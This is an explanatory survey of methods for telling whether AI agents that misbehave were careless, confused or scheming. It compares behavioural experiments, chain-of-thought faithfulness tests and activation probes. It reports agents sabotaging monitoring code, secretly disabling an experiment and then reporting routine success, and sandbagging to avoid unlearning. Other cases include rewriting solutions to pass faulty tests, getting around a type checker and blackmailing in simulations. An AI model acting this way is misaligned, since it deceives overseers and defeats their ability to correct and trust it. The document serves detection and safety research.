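# Reading an AI agent's strategy from its actions, its stated reasoning and its internal representations

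## An agent's strategy and the three places it can be read

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the model's commands, such as editing a file or running a program, and returns the results to the model. Companies now let agents work for long stretches without a person watching each step. When an agent does something alarming, the people responsible for it have to work out why it did it and what it would do next time. They can look at what the agent did, what it wrote about its reasons, and the numbers its network computed as it worked.

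Aditya and Gerson, two researchers in the MATS training programme for AI safety, begin their work on "model forensics" with a hypothetical case. A coding agent at an AI company has put a bug into the code that monitors the agent itself. This looks like strong evidence of scheming, meaning that the agent is secretly pursuing an aim its developers would reject. But language models often do odd things, and this one may have misunderstood its task or written bad code.

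The remedy depends on whether the agent was careless, confused or scheming. Better tests and a second reviewer are enough for a careless agent. A confused agent, which mistook the monitor for a slow routine the user wanted to speed up, needs clearer instructions. A crude filter that holds every edit to monitoring code until a person approves it would also prevent most of the damage. The same filter is close to useless against a schemer, which would look for another route. The company would have to cut the agent's permissions, pay for much heavier oversight or stop using it. Doing that over a slip would also be an expensive mistake, and a few false alarms would make a later, real one harder to believe. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and goes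 ahead.

The bug is invented, but similar cases have occurred in practice. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of recorded coding sessions, found that agents severely weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission in 1.9% of sessions in the SWE-chat collection. This figure is based on what the agents did, so it doesn't show how many of these acts were mistakes.

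### Strategy, plan, goal and belief

"Strategy" has an exact meaning in game theory, and most of that meaning carries over to AI agents. Slantchev (2014), in the university lecture notes *Strategies in Extensive Form Games*, defines a strategy as "a complete contingent plan of action", which names an action for every situation in which the player might have to move. One of his examples is a Cold War crisis. The USSR either issues a threat or keeps quiet. If it threatens, the United States escalates or backs down, and the USSR then escalates or backs down in reply. The USSR therefore has three decisions (whether to threaten, what to do if the US escalates, and what to do if the US backs down) with two options at each, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies. In one of the eight, the USSR keeps quiet, but if it had made a threat, it would back down if the US escalated and escalate if the US backed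 down. Those last two choices never come into play if the USSR keeps quiet. They are still part of the strategy, because whether silence is the better choice can depend on what would have followed a threat.

An outside observer who sees the USSR keep quiet can rule out the four strategies that open with a threat. The other four all open with silence and differ only in what the USSR would do in a crisis that never came, so seeing the same silence a hundred more times would not show which one the USSR is following.

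An AI agent's strategy is the rule by which it chooses actions across situations, including ones that have not yet arisen. A few observed actions can fit many such rules. If only twenty yes-or-no decisions mattered, there would be 2²⁰ possible rules, about a million, and seeing the agent make three of those decisions would still leave 131,072. Most of these are absurd, but three plausible ones ("write code fast and check little", "speed up whatever is slow", and "weaken the monitor when nobody is looking") can all produce the same bug. They would lead the agent to act differently in other situations, such as when the monitor is already fast or when the prompt mentions that a colleague will read every line.

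A language model can take different actions on different runs of the same prompt. Game theory describes this with a mixed strategy σ, which assigns a probability σ(*a* | *s*) to each action *a* available in situation *s* instead of naming one action. The probabilities in any one situation add up to 1. An agent that plants the bug in 2% of runs has a different strategy from one that plants it in 60%, but a reader cannot tell them apart from a single transcript.

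Slantchev also stresses that a player cannot make its choice depend on something it does not know. Secretly switching off the monitor therefore does not put an agent in a new situation. The agent's situation changes only if the text it receives changes, so a test of strategy has to change that text.

An agent's plan is a future step or outcome that the agent represents before acting and that shapes what it does. This is narrower than the "plan of action" in Slantchev's definition. For example, the agent has a plan if, while it is writing its edit, the network already represents that the log will stop receiving entries afterwards, and the edit depends on that representation. Another agent might produce the identical edit without such a representation. A strategy can also involve no plans. An agent that deletes any test that fails may be following a habitual rule, without representing a future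 step or outcome.

A goal is an outcome that the agent's actions keep leading towards when circumstances change, for example when the first route is blocked. A belief is information about the situation, true or false, that the network carries and the agent's actions depend on. For example, an agent might believe that nobody reads the logs. Neither word implies that the agent has human-like motives or subjective experience.

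Researchers can easily go from "the agent broke the monitor" to "the agent wanted to escape detection" without testing the inference. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research* (2026), a position paper on this type of research, proposes graded levels of evidence and a diagnostic checklist for such claims. The definitions above also help a little, because anyone who uses them is committed to a prediction. If the agent has the goal, it should look for another route when one is blocked, and if it has the belief, it should act differently when the information is changed. An investigator whose predictions fail should stop describing the agent as having that goal or belief.

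### How an agent runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle step by step for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on permissions and the current folder, and the user's request. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model then generates text. Some of it is reasoning, or chain of thought, which a model writes before or between its actions. Next comes a tool call, here a request to run a command that prints the README. The surrounding program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer prompt. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times for one request, until the model produces a message to the user ("I added a diagram...") instead of another tool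 call.

Codex sends the accumulated conversation history with every query instead of relying on the server to store it. If the agent's next step depends on that history, an investigator with the text can cut it off at any point, change a sentence and run the agent from there, as many times as the budget allows. The investigator also has to restore the files and outside services to their earlier state, which is often harder.

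An outsider's copy of the text may have gaps, though. Bolin explains that the user's machine receives the model's reasoning as a summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt, so an investigator outside the company reads a summary of the chain of thought. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the old history with a shorter list of items, one of which is also encrypted.

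Everything so far concerns text, but the network works with numbers. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. The model turns every token into a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list for each token, using the lists for the tokens before it. These lists are called activations. The model uses the final layer's list for the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the following token, so a tool call forty tokens long takes forty rounds.

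Activations are unlabeled, and a single number in a middle layer has no stated meaning. But whatever the model works out from its text before it acts has to pass through them, including anything that never appears in the chain of thought. If the agent that broke the monitor had registered that the new code was faulty, its activations would contain a trace of that, whether or not it wrote about it.

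### Three read-outs

A read-out is one way of measuring the agent's strategy. The behavioural read-out uses the agent's actions, and it usually means running a task many times with one thing changed. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to polish a fundraising email for a firm whose files revealed that its technology was used to surveil an ethnic minority. The model often wrote the problem into the email. When the researchers varied the recipient, the model disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when the email went to the firm's board, 29% when it went to a reporter and 11% when it went to landlords. This looks more like a rule of warning people who have a stake in the company than a general rule like "expose abuses", and a reader could not have told the two apart from the original email alone.

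The verbal read-out comes in two forms that are easily confused. One is the reasoning the agent writes while it acts. The other is the self-report, which the model gives when somebody asks about its reasons, beliefs or habits. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, an agent at an AI laboratory objected to an experiment and then secretly disabled it. Beforehand, it wrote plainly in its reasoning that open resistance would fail, so the intervention had to be subtle. In its status summary afterwards, it reported a routine success. It admitted what it had done only when a colleague asked pointed questions about whether the run had used the approved files.

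Those texts came from one model in one episode, but only the reasoning could have helped to produce the sabotage, because it came first and was part of the text from which the model generated its next command. (Whether it did is a matter of faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the action.) The later answers came after the act was over. A model can also compose such an answer by rereading the transcript, without any special access to what went on inside it. It can infer from a question that somebody is interested, which may change its answer. But questions can elicit information that no transcript contains, such as what the agent would do in a situation it has never met.

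The neural read-out uses the network's activations. For the broken monitor, researchers might collect activations from many cases in which a model writes code that it can elsewhere identify as faulty, and from many in which it writes sound code. They would then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets apart, and apply it to the activations from the moment the agent wrote the bug. If the probe classified them as "faulty", that would be evidence against simple carelessness. It would not prove much alone, since the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies faulty code, such as difficulty. It also would not show whether the information influenced the action. To test that, researchers change the activations and see whether the action changes, a technique called steering. All of this requires access to the network's internals, which the developer has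 but outsiders have only for models whose parameters are public. Aditya and Gerson worked without it, using only text and actions.

### Why one read-out is not enough

Outside the laboratory, nobody can check a reading against the agent's true strategy. Aditya and Gerson regard agreement between methods that fail in different ways as the closest substitute for that check. *Model Incrimination*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses much the same standard of evidence, namely that independent experiments should point to the same conclusion.

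Some invented numbers show how much combining the read-outs can help. Suppose that one in a hundred agents caught with a bug like this one is a schemer, and that each read-out gives the result "deliberate" for 80% of schemers and 10% of the others. Each such result multiplies the odds of scheming by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. The odds start at 1 to 99. After one result of "deliberate" they are 8 to 99, a probability of about 7%, so the agent is still very probably not a schemer. After two they are 64 to 99, or 39%, and after three 512 to 99, or 84%. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the read-outs err independently. If all three always gave the same result, the second and third would add no information and the probability would stay at 7%.

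Errors in the three readings may be partly independent. Changing the prompt and observing the agent's actions can mislead if the change alters more than the researchers intended. Written reasoning misleads when it leaves out what drove the action, and a probe misleads when it detects the wrong feature. None of these faults causes the others, but some errors, such as those that arise when the agent recognises a test, can affect all three readings at once.

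Disagreement is also informative. Suppose the chain of thought describes a routine clean-up, the agent breaks the monitor only when the prompt suggests that nobody will review the change, and the probe reads "faulty" each time. An investigator then has to work out both which strategy the agent has and why its own account differs from that strategy. Answering one question does not answer the other, because a careless agent may cover up its slip and a saboteur may confess under questioning, as the one in the simulation did. The account may differ because the model is withholding something it could have reported (concealment), or because it has no accurate description of itself to give. The account may also be right and the probe wrong. Judging whether an account is false, and why, requires an estimate of the strategy to compare it with, and that estimate has to start from a list of candidate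 strategies that predict different actions.

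## Listing rival strategies and testing them on the agent's actions

An investigator who opens a transcript with one explanation in mind will usually find support for it. A low test score, for example, could come from a model that misread the test or from one that is hiding its ability. So the investigator should write down the rival strategies, and what each one predicts, before looking at the results that will be used to choose between them.

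Researchers mostly draw up the list of rival strategies by reading the agent's transcripts. In *Model Incrimination*'s protocol, they read the agent's chain of thought for hypotheses about what drives it, then change the environment to test them. They can't test a hypothesis on the same transcripts it came from, because they chose it to fit those transcripts. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) lists explicit measures against this kind of circular analysis among its contributions.

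### What each strategy predicts

Aditya and Gerson adapted an example from earlier work on scheming. A model has to answer ten arithmetic questions. It reads in a documentation file that if it scores above 50%, the company won't deploy it and will instead put it through "unlearning", training that removes its knowledge of arithmetic. Some models then get questions wrong on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The table gives three strategies that could produce a low score, with predictions an investigator could write down in advance.

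| Strategy | Actions | Words | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confused**: the model can't work out what counts as a good answer | Scores scatter instead of clustering just under the threshold. Plainer wording raises them. | Conflicting readings of the task, with no decision to answer wrongly | No sign that the model had the right answer and rejected it |
| **Obeying a supposed instruction**: the model takes the file as a request to score low | Scores sit at or just under 50%. They recover once the text makes clear that the user wants full effort, even if the penalty still applies. | "The user wants me under 50%", which the model repeats when asked | The right answer appears in the activations before the model gives a wrong one, along with a representation of a request |
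| **Protecting itself**: the model is avoiding the penalty | Scores sit at or just under 50% while the penalty applies, whatever the user wants. They recover if the penalty falls on somebody else. | Talk of unlearning or deployment, or a cover story | The right answer appears here too, and weakening the representation of the penalty restores the score |

Some of these predictions are much more useful than others. If a probe finds the right answer in the activations, or the score falls just under the threshold, that counts against confusion but doesn't help to choose between obedience and self-protection. To separate those two, an investigator has to make the user's wishes clear and leave the penalty in place.

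The model might also be bad at arithmetic. Aditya and Gerson checked this by reversing the threat, so that a score below 50% would trigger the unlearning. Low scores almost disappeared (5 of 432 runs).

The true strategy may be missing from the list. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on model forensics, collects ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations. In one, investigators planted fake, defamatory material about Anthropic in web search results, and Claude Opus 4.5 made up results of its own. This looked like deception, but the model had mistaken the material for a prompt injection (commands hidden in text an agent will read), which it had been trained to ignore. Few people would have put that explanation on a first list, so it is sensible to reserve some probability for "none of these".

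Investigators also have to describe the action in enough detail to tell rival strategies apart. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks in which one of the tests contradicted the correct solution. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 episodes and Kimi K3 in 83, both by rewriting their solutions to pass the faulty test. Gemini never explained the conflict, whereas Kimi explained it in 70 of its 83 cheating episodes and asked the team to correct the test. An investigator who recorded only "cheated" would have treated two quite different strategies as the same.

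### Different strategies with the same record

Even a complete list doesn't help if the agent is never in a situation where the rivals would act differently. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a simple case. In each round, two players choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better when both cooperate than when both defect. Suppose that the audited agent follows one of three strategies:

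- Always-cooperate plays C in every round.
- Tit-for-tat starts with C and then copies the opponent's previous move.
- Grim trigger plays C until the opponent defects once, and D forever after.

Against an opponent that always cooperates, all three strategies play C in every round, so an observer can't tell them apart by their actions. The same is true of the USSR's four silent strategies in the Cold War example.

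So the investigator has the opponent defect once and then go back to cooperating. The agent responds with D, then C. This is what tit-for-tat prescribes, whereas grim trigger prescribes D, D and always-cooperate prescribes C, C. That would settle the matter if the agent never slipped. Suppose instead that in each round it has a 5% chance of playing the opposite of what its strategy prescribes, independently of the other rounds. The probability of seeing D, then C under each strategy is:

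- tit-for-tat: 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025
- grim trigger: 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475
- always-cooperate: 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475

If the three strategies were equally probable beforehand, the probability of tit-for-tat is now 0.9025 / (0.9025 + 0.0475 + 0.0475), or about 90%. The other two have just under 5% each. The same response in a second, fresh game would raise tit-for-tat to about 99.4%.

That 90% depends on the list of strategies and on the assumed error rate. Suppose the investigator ran the test in round 10 and then thought of a fourth strategy, "copy the opponent until round 50, then always defect". This strategy fits the record as well as tit-for-tat does, so with four equal priors the probability of tit-for-tat falls to 47.5%. If the agent slips half the time, D followed by C has a probability of 0.25 under every strategy, so the test can't distinguish between them.

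The error rate is part of a more general problem. An investigator can't identify an agent's goal from its actions alone, because the actions also depend on how well the agent pursues that goal. A model that scores 45% may be aiming for 45%, or aiming for 100% and making many mistakes. At the extreme, an agent that wants high scores but always picks the action it should rank worst behaves, in every situation, exactly like an agent that wants low scores and always picks the best action for getting them, so no behavioural test could tell them apart. The investigator has to assume something about the agent's competence, for example that its errors are rare or don't all point in one direction. The reversed threat in the arithmetic test makes such an assumption reasonable, since a model that does well when high scores are safe probably isn't making mistakes by accident when they are dangerous.

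According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the core problem of model forensics is that behaviour underdetermines motivation. The paper also describes an attempt to build two agents that behave the same way but have different motives. One agent had to pay back a friend and, as a side task, send money to an address one letter different from the friend's. For the other, a model paid back the friend normally, and the researchers then edited its transcript so that the friend's address contained the wrong letter throughout. Both transcripts show a payment to the wrong address, but only the first agent's was deliberate.

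An experiment can often be designed so that rival strategies lead to different actions. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the others show it 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds and then names the biased one. The best policy is to press whichever button currently looks most likely to be biased. A player that keeps pressing the same button may be following that policy, or it may just be repeating itself. To distinguish the two, the researchers blocked up to three of the buttons in each round. When the favourite is blocked, a player that follows the evidence should press the most likely button still available.

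Guiomar and colleagues also went beyond a short list of strategies by fitting a model with adjustable parameters to the choices. One parameter, β, controls memory. If β is positive, evidence from round *u* has a weight of exp(−β(*t* − *u*)) by round *t*, so old evidence fades. If β is zero, all rounds count equally, and if it is negative, the earliest evidence counts most. In a long game, a player with a negative β soon stops getting better at the final choice, while a player with a positive β improves late. These patterns let the researchers estimate β from choices alone.

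The analysis also shows where a player goes wrong. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. The button it chose had about a 25% probability of being the biased one, no better than chance. With extended reasoning, this rose to 61% by the end of the longest games. An overall success rate would not have shown whether the model was collecting poor evidence or making poor use of good evidence.

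### Editing the situation and running it again

Real agents work in messier settings than button games, but the approach is similar. In a counterfactual edit, researchers change one feature of the prompt or environment to see whether the action changes. In resampling, they run the model repeatedly from a chosen point in a transcript. Detecting a modest effect takes many runs. If an agent does something in 65 of 100 runs, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way, so a drop to 60 of 100 after an edit would be weak evidence that the edit had an effect.

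Aditya and Gerson's fundraising email is a good example of how far this can go. Kimi K2.5 told investors about the surveillance in 65% of runs, which the researchers call whistleblowing. When they replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the rate was 0%. Then they went through the possible reasons:

- Removing the ethical content, by having the product track vehicles instead of people, cut the rate to 35%.
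- Stating that investors faced no financial risk cut it to 54%.
- Removing a sentence that described the work as an automated workflow cut it to 51%.
- Warning that disclosure would most likely put the company out of business left it at 57%, so protecting the company was not much of a motive.

Ethical concern was the biggest single reason for disclosure, but the agent still disclosed in a third of runs without it. The disclosure rate fell close to zero (about 3%) only when the researchers removed several reasons together.

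The company's location had a large effect only after the researchers removed other reasons for the action. At first, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden changed the rate from 65% to 59%, which was not statistically significant. With several other reasons removed, the same move changed it from 18% to 13%. Once the researchers had also removed a cue that the email misrepresented the business, the move cut the rate from 19% to 3%. This can happen whenever a model has two reasons that are each enough for the action. Removing only one changes nothing, so an investigator who tests them one at a time will wrongly dismiss both.

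The difference between the board and the landlords showed that the recipient mattered too. Other recipients fit the same rule of warning people with a stake in the company. A potential acquirer got a warning in 56% of runs and a regulator in only 23%. But the rule isn't complete. In a variant about moving people off their land for infrastructure, a general assurance that everything was lawful cut disclosure from 62% to 33%, while one that cited specific statutes cut it only to 46%. Aditya and Gerson say they are unsure why.

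Resampling from partway through a run can show when the outcome became likely. In another of their environments, the model has 15 guesses to find a secret number, with unreliable feedback, and it can cheat by opening the file that contains the number. Kimi K2.5 cheated in 6 of 99 runs. The researchers kept only the first paragraph of reasoning from one of those six runs and had the model continue from there 29 times. It cheated in 25 of them, although the paragraph only restates the rules and doesn't mention cheating. This is a single starting point, but it suggests that a 6% average can combine runs that were likely to end in cheating almost from the start with many in which cheating was never likely.

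Edits are most informative when a hypothesis predicts a pattern and not just a difference. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to set up a type checker for a codebase and commit a file that passed it. The codebase was full of old type errors that blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model found a way around the checker instead of fixing all the errors. It took fewer shortcuts as the number of errors fell, as we would expect if it was avoiding effort. If it honestly thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have recommended this when asked about the case in the third person, but it never did.

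The researchers also tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting that if it knew, it would pick the narrow review more often after taking a shortcut. It didn't, but they treat this as only weak evidence that Kimi was unaware, since it may have recognised the test or not understood that the narrow review would hide anything. They advise changing one's mind very little when a prediction like this fails, unless there is good reason to think that a model that did know would have behaved as predicted.

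Companies have also started editing transcripts of real incidents. Anthropic modified a transcript from its model Claude Mythos 5 to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions.

### Was o3 confused?

The arithmetic test led to a dispute about how much an edit can prove. Aditya and Gerson had noticed that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 kept going back and forth in its chain of thought about whether the user wanted a high score or a low one. They wrote two sets of edits to remove this ambiguity without telling the model to do its best. One set removed the line "We want to see if you can be deployed", marked the section about the penalty as a comment for developers, and made the documentation longer. The other moved the penalty into a changelog, a record of past changes to the file. The changelog said the policy still applied and the developers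 had removed it from the documentation only so that models would not see it.

R1's sandbagging rate fell from 60.5% to 4.2%, and the same approach reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to 0%. According to the write-up, ambiguous instructions fully explained both models' behaviour.

A researcher who had worked on earlier anti-scheming stress tests disagreed about o3. In those tests, o3 underperformed when the file described unlearning or a halt to its deployment as the consequence of a high score, but not when the file described some other consequence. If o3 had been misreading a strange document as an instruction, it should have misread the other versions too. He also objected to the method, arguing that some combination of edits will make almost any misbehaviour disappear, even in a model deliberately trained to sandbag, so an investigator could explain away real misconduct indefinitely.

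Aditya and Gerson's side replied that the consequence mattered because it created a conflict in the prompt. The user's statement "we want to see if you can be deployed" does contradict a document saying that high scorers won't be deployed, and this conflict arises only when the penalty concerns deployment. The critic then produced results from prompts without the user's line. The pattern remained in many of them, and Aditya and Gerson's side accepted that this answered their point. They also replied that nobody had searched for an edit that worked. The researchers had written the edits for R1, aimed them only at confusion about the user's wishes, and applied them to o3 without further adjustment. They conceded that their conclusion about o3 was too strongly worded, partly because they could not read its full chain of thought.

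There is good evidence that R1 sandbags because it is confused. Its reasoning shows the confusion, and clearing that up removes nearly all of the sandbagging while the penalty still applies. For o3, the changelog result fits the obedience row of the table, and the sensitivity to the type of penalty fits the self-protection row. Both explanations can be true if o3 sandbags partly because it thinks the user wants it to and partly to avoid the penalty. The claim based on the stress tests was only that the penalty was part of the cause, and that still seems to hold. The two groups also used different versions of the documentation, so a better test would combine the changelog edit with different penalties in one environment.

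### Many factors and many behaviours

These case studies each examine one behaviour in depth. In a broader study published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Järviniemi and colleagues picked 12 features of an agent's situation and built 11 environments in which they could switch each feature on or off independently. They did more than 600,000 runs across 23 models, setting the features at random. In each run, they recorded whether the agent did something unsanctioned, such as deleting messages that proposed restricting it.

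To separate the effects, they used Bayesian generalised linear models. For a yes-or-no outcome, the basic form of such a model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₁₂*x*₁₂

where *p* is the probability of the unsanctioned action, each *x* is 1 if a feature is on and 0 if it is off, and each *b* is the size of that feature's effect. The Bayesian part means that the analysis gives a range of plausible values for each *b*. Switching a feature on multiplies the odds *p* / (1 − *p*) by e to the power *b*, which is called the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a 10% rate to about 14% and a 50% rate to 60%.

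Six of the twelve features in UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent with goals of its own. They included human monitoring, a threat to the model's continued operation, and a conflict between its goals and those of its operators. The other six included the date of the scenario and instructions not to do anything humans would disapprove of. Strategic features accounted for roughly half of the changes in behaviour overall, and for between 30% and 70% in most individual models. Of the strategic features, an explicit goal and a goal conflict had the largest effects, with odds ratios of around 1.5. The paper found no overall trend with capability, but some evidence that more capable models respond more to goal conflicts.

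The fifty-fifty split doesn't mean much, because a different choice of twelve features could have produced a different split, as UK AISI acknowledges. The effects of individual features are more informative. They are evidence against both the view that unsanctioned acts are all random glitches and the view that these models are consistent schemers. But they don't establish why a feature matters. A goal conflict might lead a model to delete messages because deletion serves its goal, or only because the conflict draws the model's attention to the option of deleting them. Switching features at random helps with the problem of masked causes, because it tests each feature with the others both on and off. But an effect as conditional as Kimi's response to Sweden would still look small in an average.

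A human still has to choose the twelve features. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated that part too, with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It works in four steps:

1. CHIVE runs the target model 30 times on each of a large set of prompts, which can come from real user conversations.
2. Another model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
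3. An investigating agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each experiment it edits the prompt, resamples the target and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Google's model Gemma made a coding error, and the investigating agent attributed it to misleading parameter names. If that is right, renaming the parameters should remove the error. Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured results of such edits rather than treating the written explanations as ground truth, because a language model wrote the explanations and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. The full paper, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), states that the explanations are claims about behaviour only, not about the model's internal computation or the training data behind it.

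Karvonen and colleagues also used the measurements to check whether reading activations helps to predict behaviour. They showed an agent a transcript and a claim that some edit would change the behaviour, and asked it to estimate the probability that the claim was true. Some of these agents could also make five queries to a tool that reads the target's activations. None of the three kinds of tool improved on reading the transcript alone. Their outputs usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the text, but almost never indicated whether one caused the other. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools may still be more useful in cases of concealment. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims from such tools are only suggestive until somebody tests them with an experiment.

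Automated experiments are also noisy. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reused CHIVE on the model Qwen3.6-27B, with 10 responses per prompt instead of 30. With so few, a rate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 points. In one set of 1,753 edits, the researchers kept only those that changed the behaviour by at least 50 points or by at most 10. That makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves out moderate effects, which were a large part of what the email study found.

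### What actions miss

All of these methods depend on the behaviour showing up in the runs. If an agent misbehaves in none of 1,000 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the usual 95% bound is 3 divided by the number of runs). At that rate, an agent that handles a million tasks would misbehave about 3,000 times. Extra runs lower the bound only for situations like the tested ones. If the agent misbehaves only when a certain name or date appears, runs without that name or date won't reveal the behaviour.

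A conclusion that looks safe can also fail in a situation nobody has tried. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated blatantly at puzzles, and that changes to the prompt hardly stopped it. Most of the cheating went away when the researchers had it play against a human. Without that test, an investigator could reasonably have concluded that the model cheats whenever it can. Aditya and Gerson had a similar difficulty with DeepSeek v3.2 in an environment where they could vary who had tampered with a test and why. The effect of one depended on the other, and they say they would have little confidence in predicting the model's behaviour for an untested combination.

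Finally, an edit can change more than the researcher intended, or fail to remove its target. In the same tampering environment, R1 finds a note from an earlier instance of itself, explaining that it made the test questions too easy so that the model wouldn't be used for autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 said no in 46.9% of runs, but in only 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing employee. This looks as though R1 aims to be consistent with its earlier self. But changing the note's author might also have made the note less believable, giving R1 less reason to go along with it regardless of loyalty. Both explanations fit the same actions, so Aditya and Gerson had to check the chain of thought. R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%), and removing sentences about the earlier instance from its reasoning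 also made it lie less often.

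## Reading the reasoning an agent writes while it acts

The value of a chain of thought as evidence depends on how it relates to the action. Suppose the agent that broke the monitor had written "this function is slow, so I'll replace it".

The model may depend on the sentence to work out what edit to make. If so, changing the sentence should change the edit, and nobody should be able to predict the edit from the activations before the reasoning starts.

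The agent's written reasoning may also be incomplete. The slowness and a line in the prompt about nobody reading the logs may both have influenced the agent, though it never mentions that line. In that case, changing the sentence about the slowness should have some effect on what the agent does, and so should deleting the line about the logs.

Or the model may have written the sentence to justify a choice it had already made. If so, the edit should be predictable before the model writes the sentence, and should stay the same when somebody changes the sentence. A long transcript can easily contain a mixture of these cases.

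### Planted hints

In the most common test of faithfulness, researchers give the model a reason to choose a particular answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Hints that point to a wrong answer work best, because a model that switches to the right one may have solved the question on the second try.

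In 2025 Anthropic ran this test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and R1 in 39%. For more troubling hints, such as an answer the model had supposedly got through unauthorised access, Claude mentioned the hint in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded them for following wrong hints. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

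A year later, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint test on 12 reasoning models with public parameters. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

Part of the gap between these results and Anthropic's much lower ones comes from the scoring. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used three methods to score the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed an answer. A search for set phrases like "the professor suggested" counted 74.4% as faithful, and the same search backed up by a panel of three language models counted 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, counted 69.7%. For R1 alone, the panel method gave 94.8% and Sonnet 74.8%. Anthropic's 39% came from a different prompt and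 a different version of R1, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to the judge.

The judges disagreed most about hints that appeal to someone's opinion. Of 2,034 such cases, the panel method and Sonnet both called 1,095 faithful and 54 unfaithful. In 883 cases only the panel method said "faithful", and in 2 cases only Sonnet did. They therefore agreed 56.5% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. The panel method said "faithful" in 97.25% of cases and Sonnet in 53.93%, so two judges giving those proportions of answers at random would agree in

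0.9725 × 0.5393 + 0.0275 × 0.4607 ≈ 53.7%

of cases. Cohen's κ, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judges achieved: (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

This is because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it mattered. It can write "the professor thinks it's B, but let me work through it" and then produce a bad argument for B. The phrase search counts this as faithful, but a stricter judge may not. The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet. The stricter standard is usually the relevant one for an investigator, but a bare mention is still useful because it shows which feature of the prompt to edit.

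It also matters which text the investigator can see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared models' reasoning with their answers to the user. In 55.4% of cases where a model followed a misleading hint, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In another 11.8%, the model acknowledged the hint in neither. Answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning behind them, so this doesn't show that the models were hiding anything. But someone who reads only an agent's messages to its user would miss the hint's influence in more than half of these cases.

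Hint tests also produce no data about a model that ignores the hints, and they use quiz questions that a model can often answer without writing any reasoning. And they can't show what role the written reasoning played when the model didn't mention the hint. To learn that, researchers have to alter the reasoning text itself.

### Removing and resampling sentences

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulation in which models blackmail a company employee. The models sometimes write sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which could be the motive. To test this, the researchers took 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. They cut each transcript just before a given sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and compared the outcomes with and without the sentence.

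The difficulty is that a reasoning model often brings a deleted idea back a few lines later. The researchers therefore delete it again, and count how many interventions it takes before the idea stays away. They call this count the sentence's resilience. To measure the sentence's importance, they use only the continuations in which its content never returns:

importance = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *i* when the content is absent, and *q*ᵢ is its probability when the sentence is present. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the sentence makes no difference to the probabilities and grows as the two distributions become more different.

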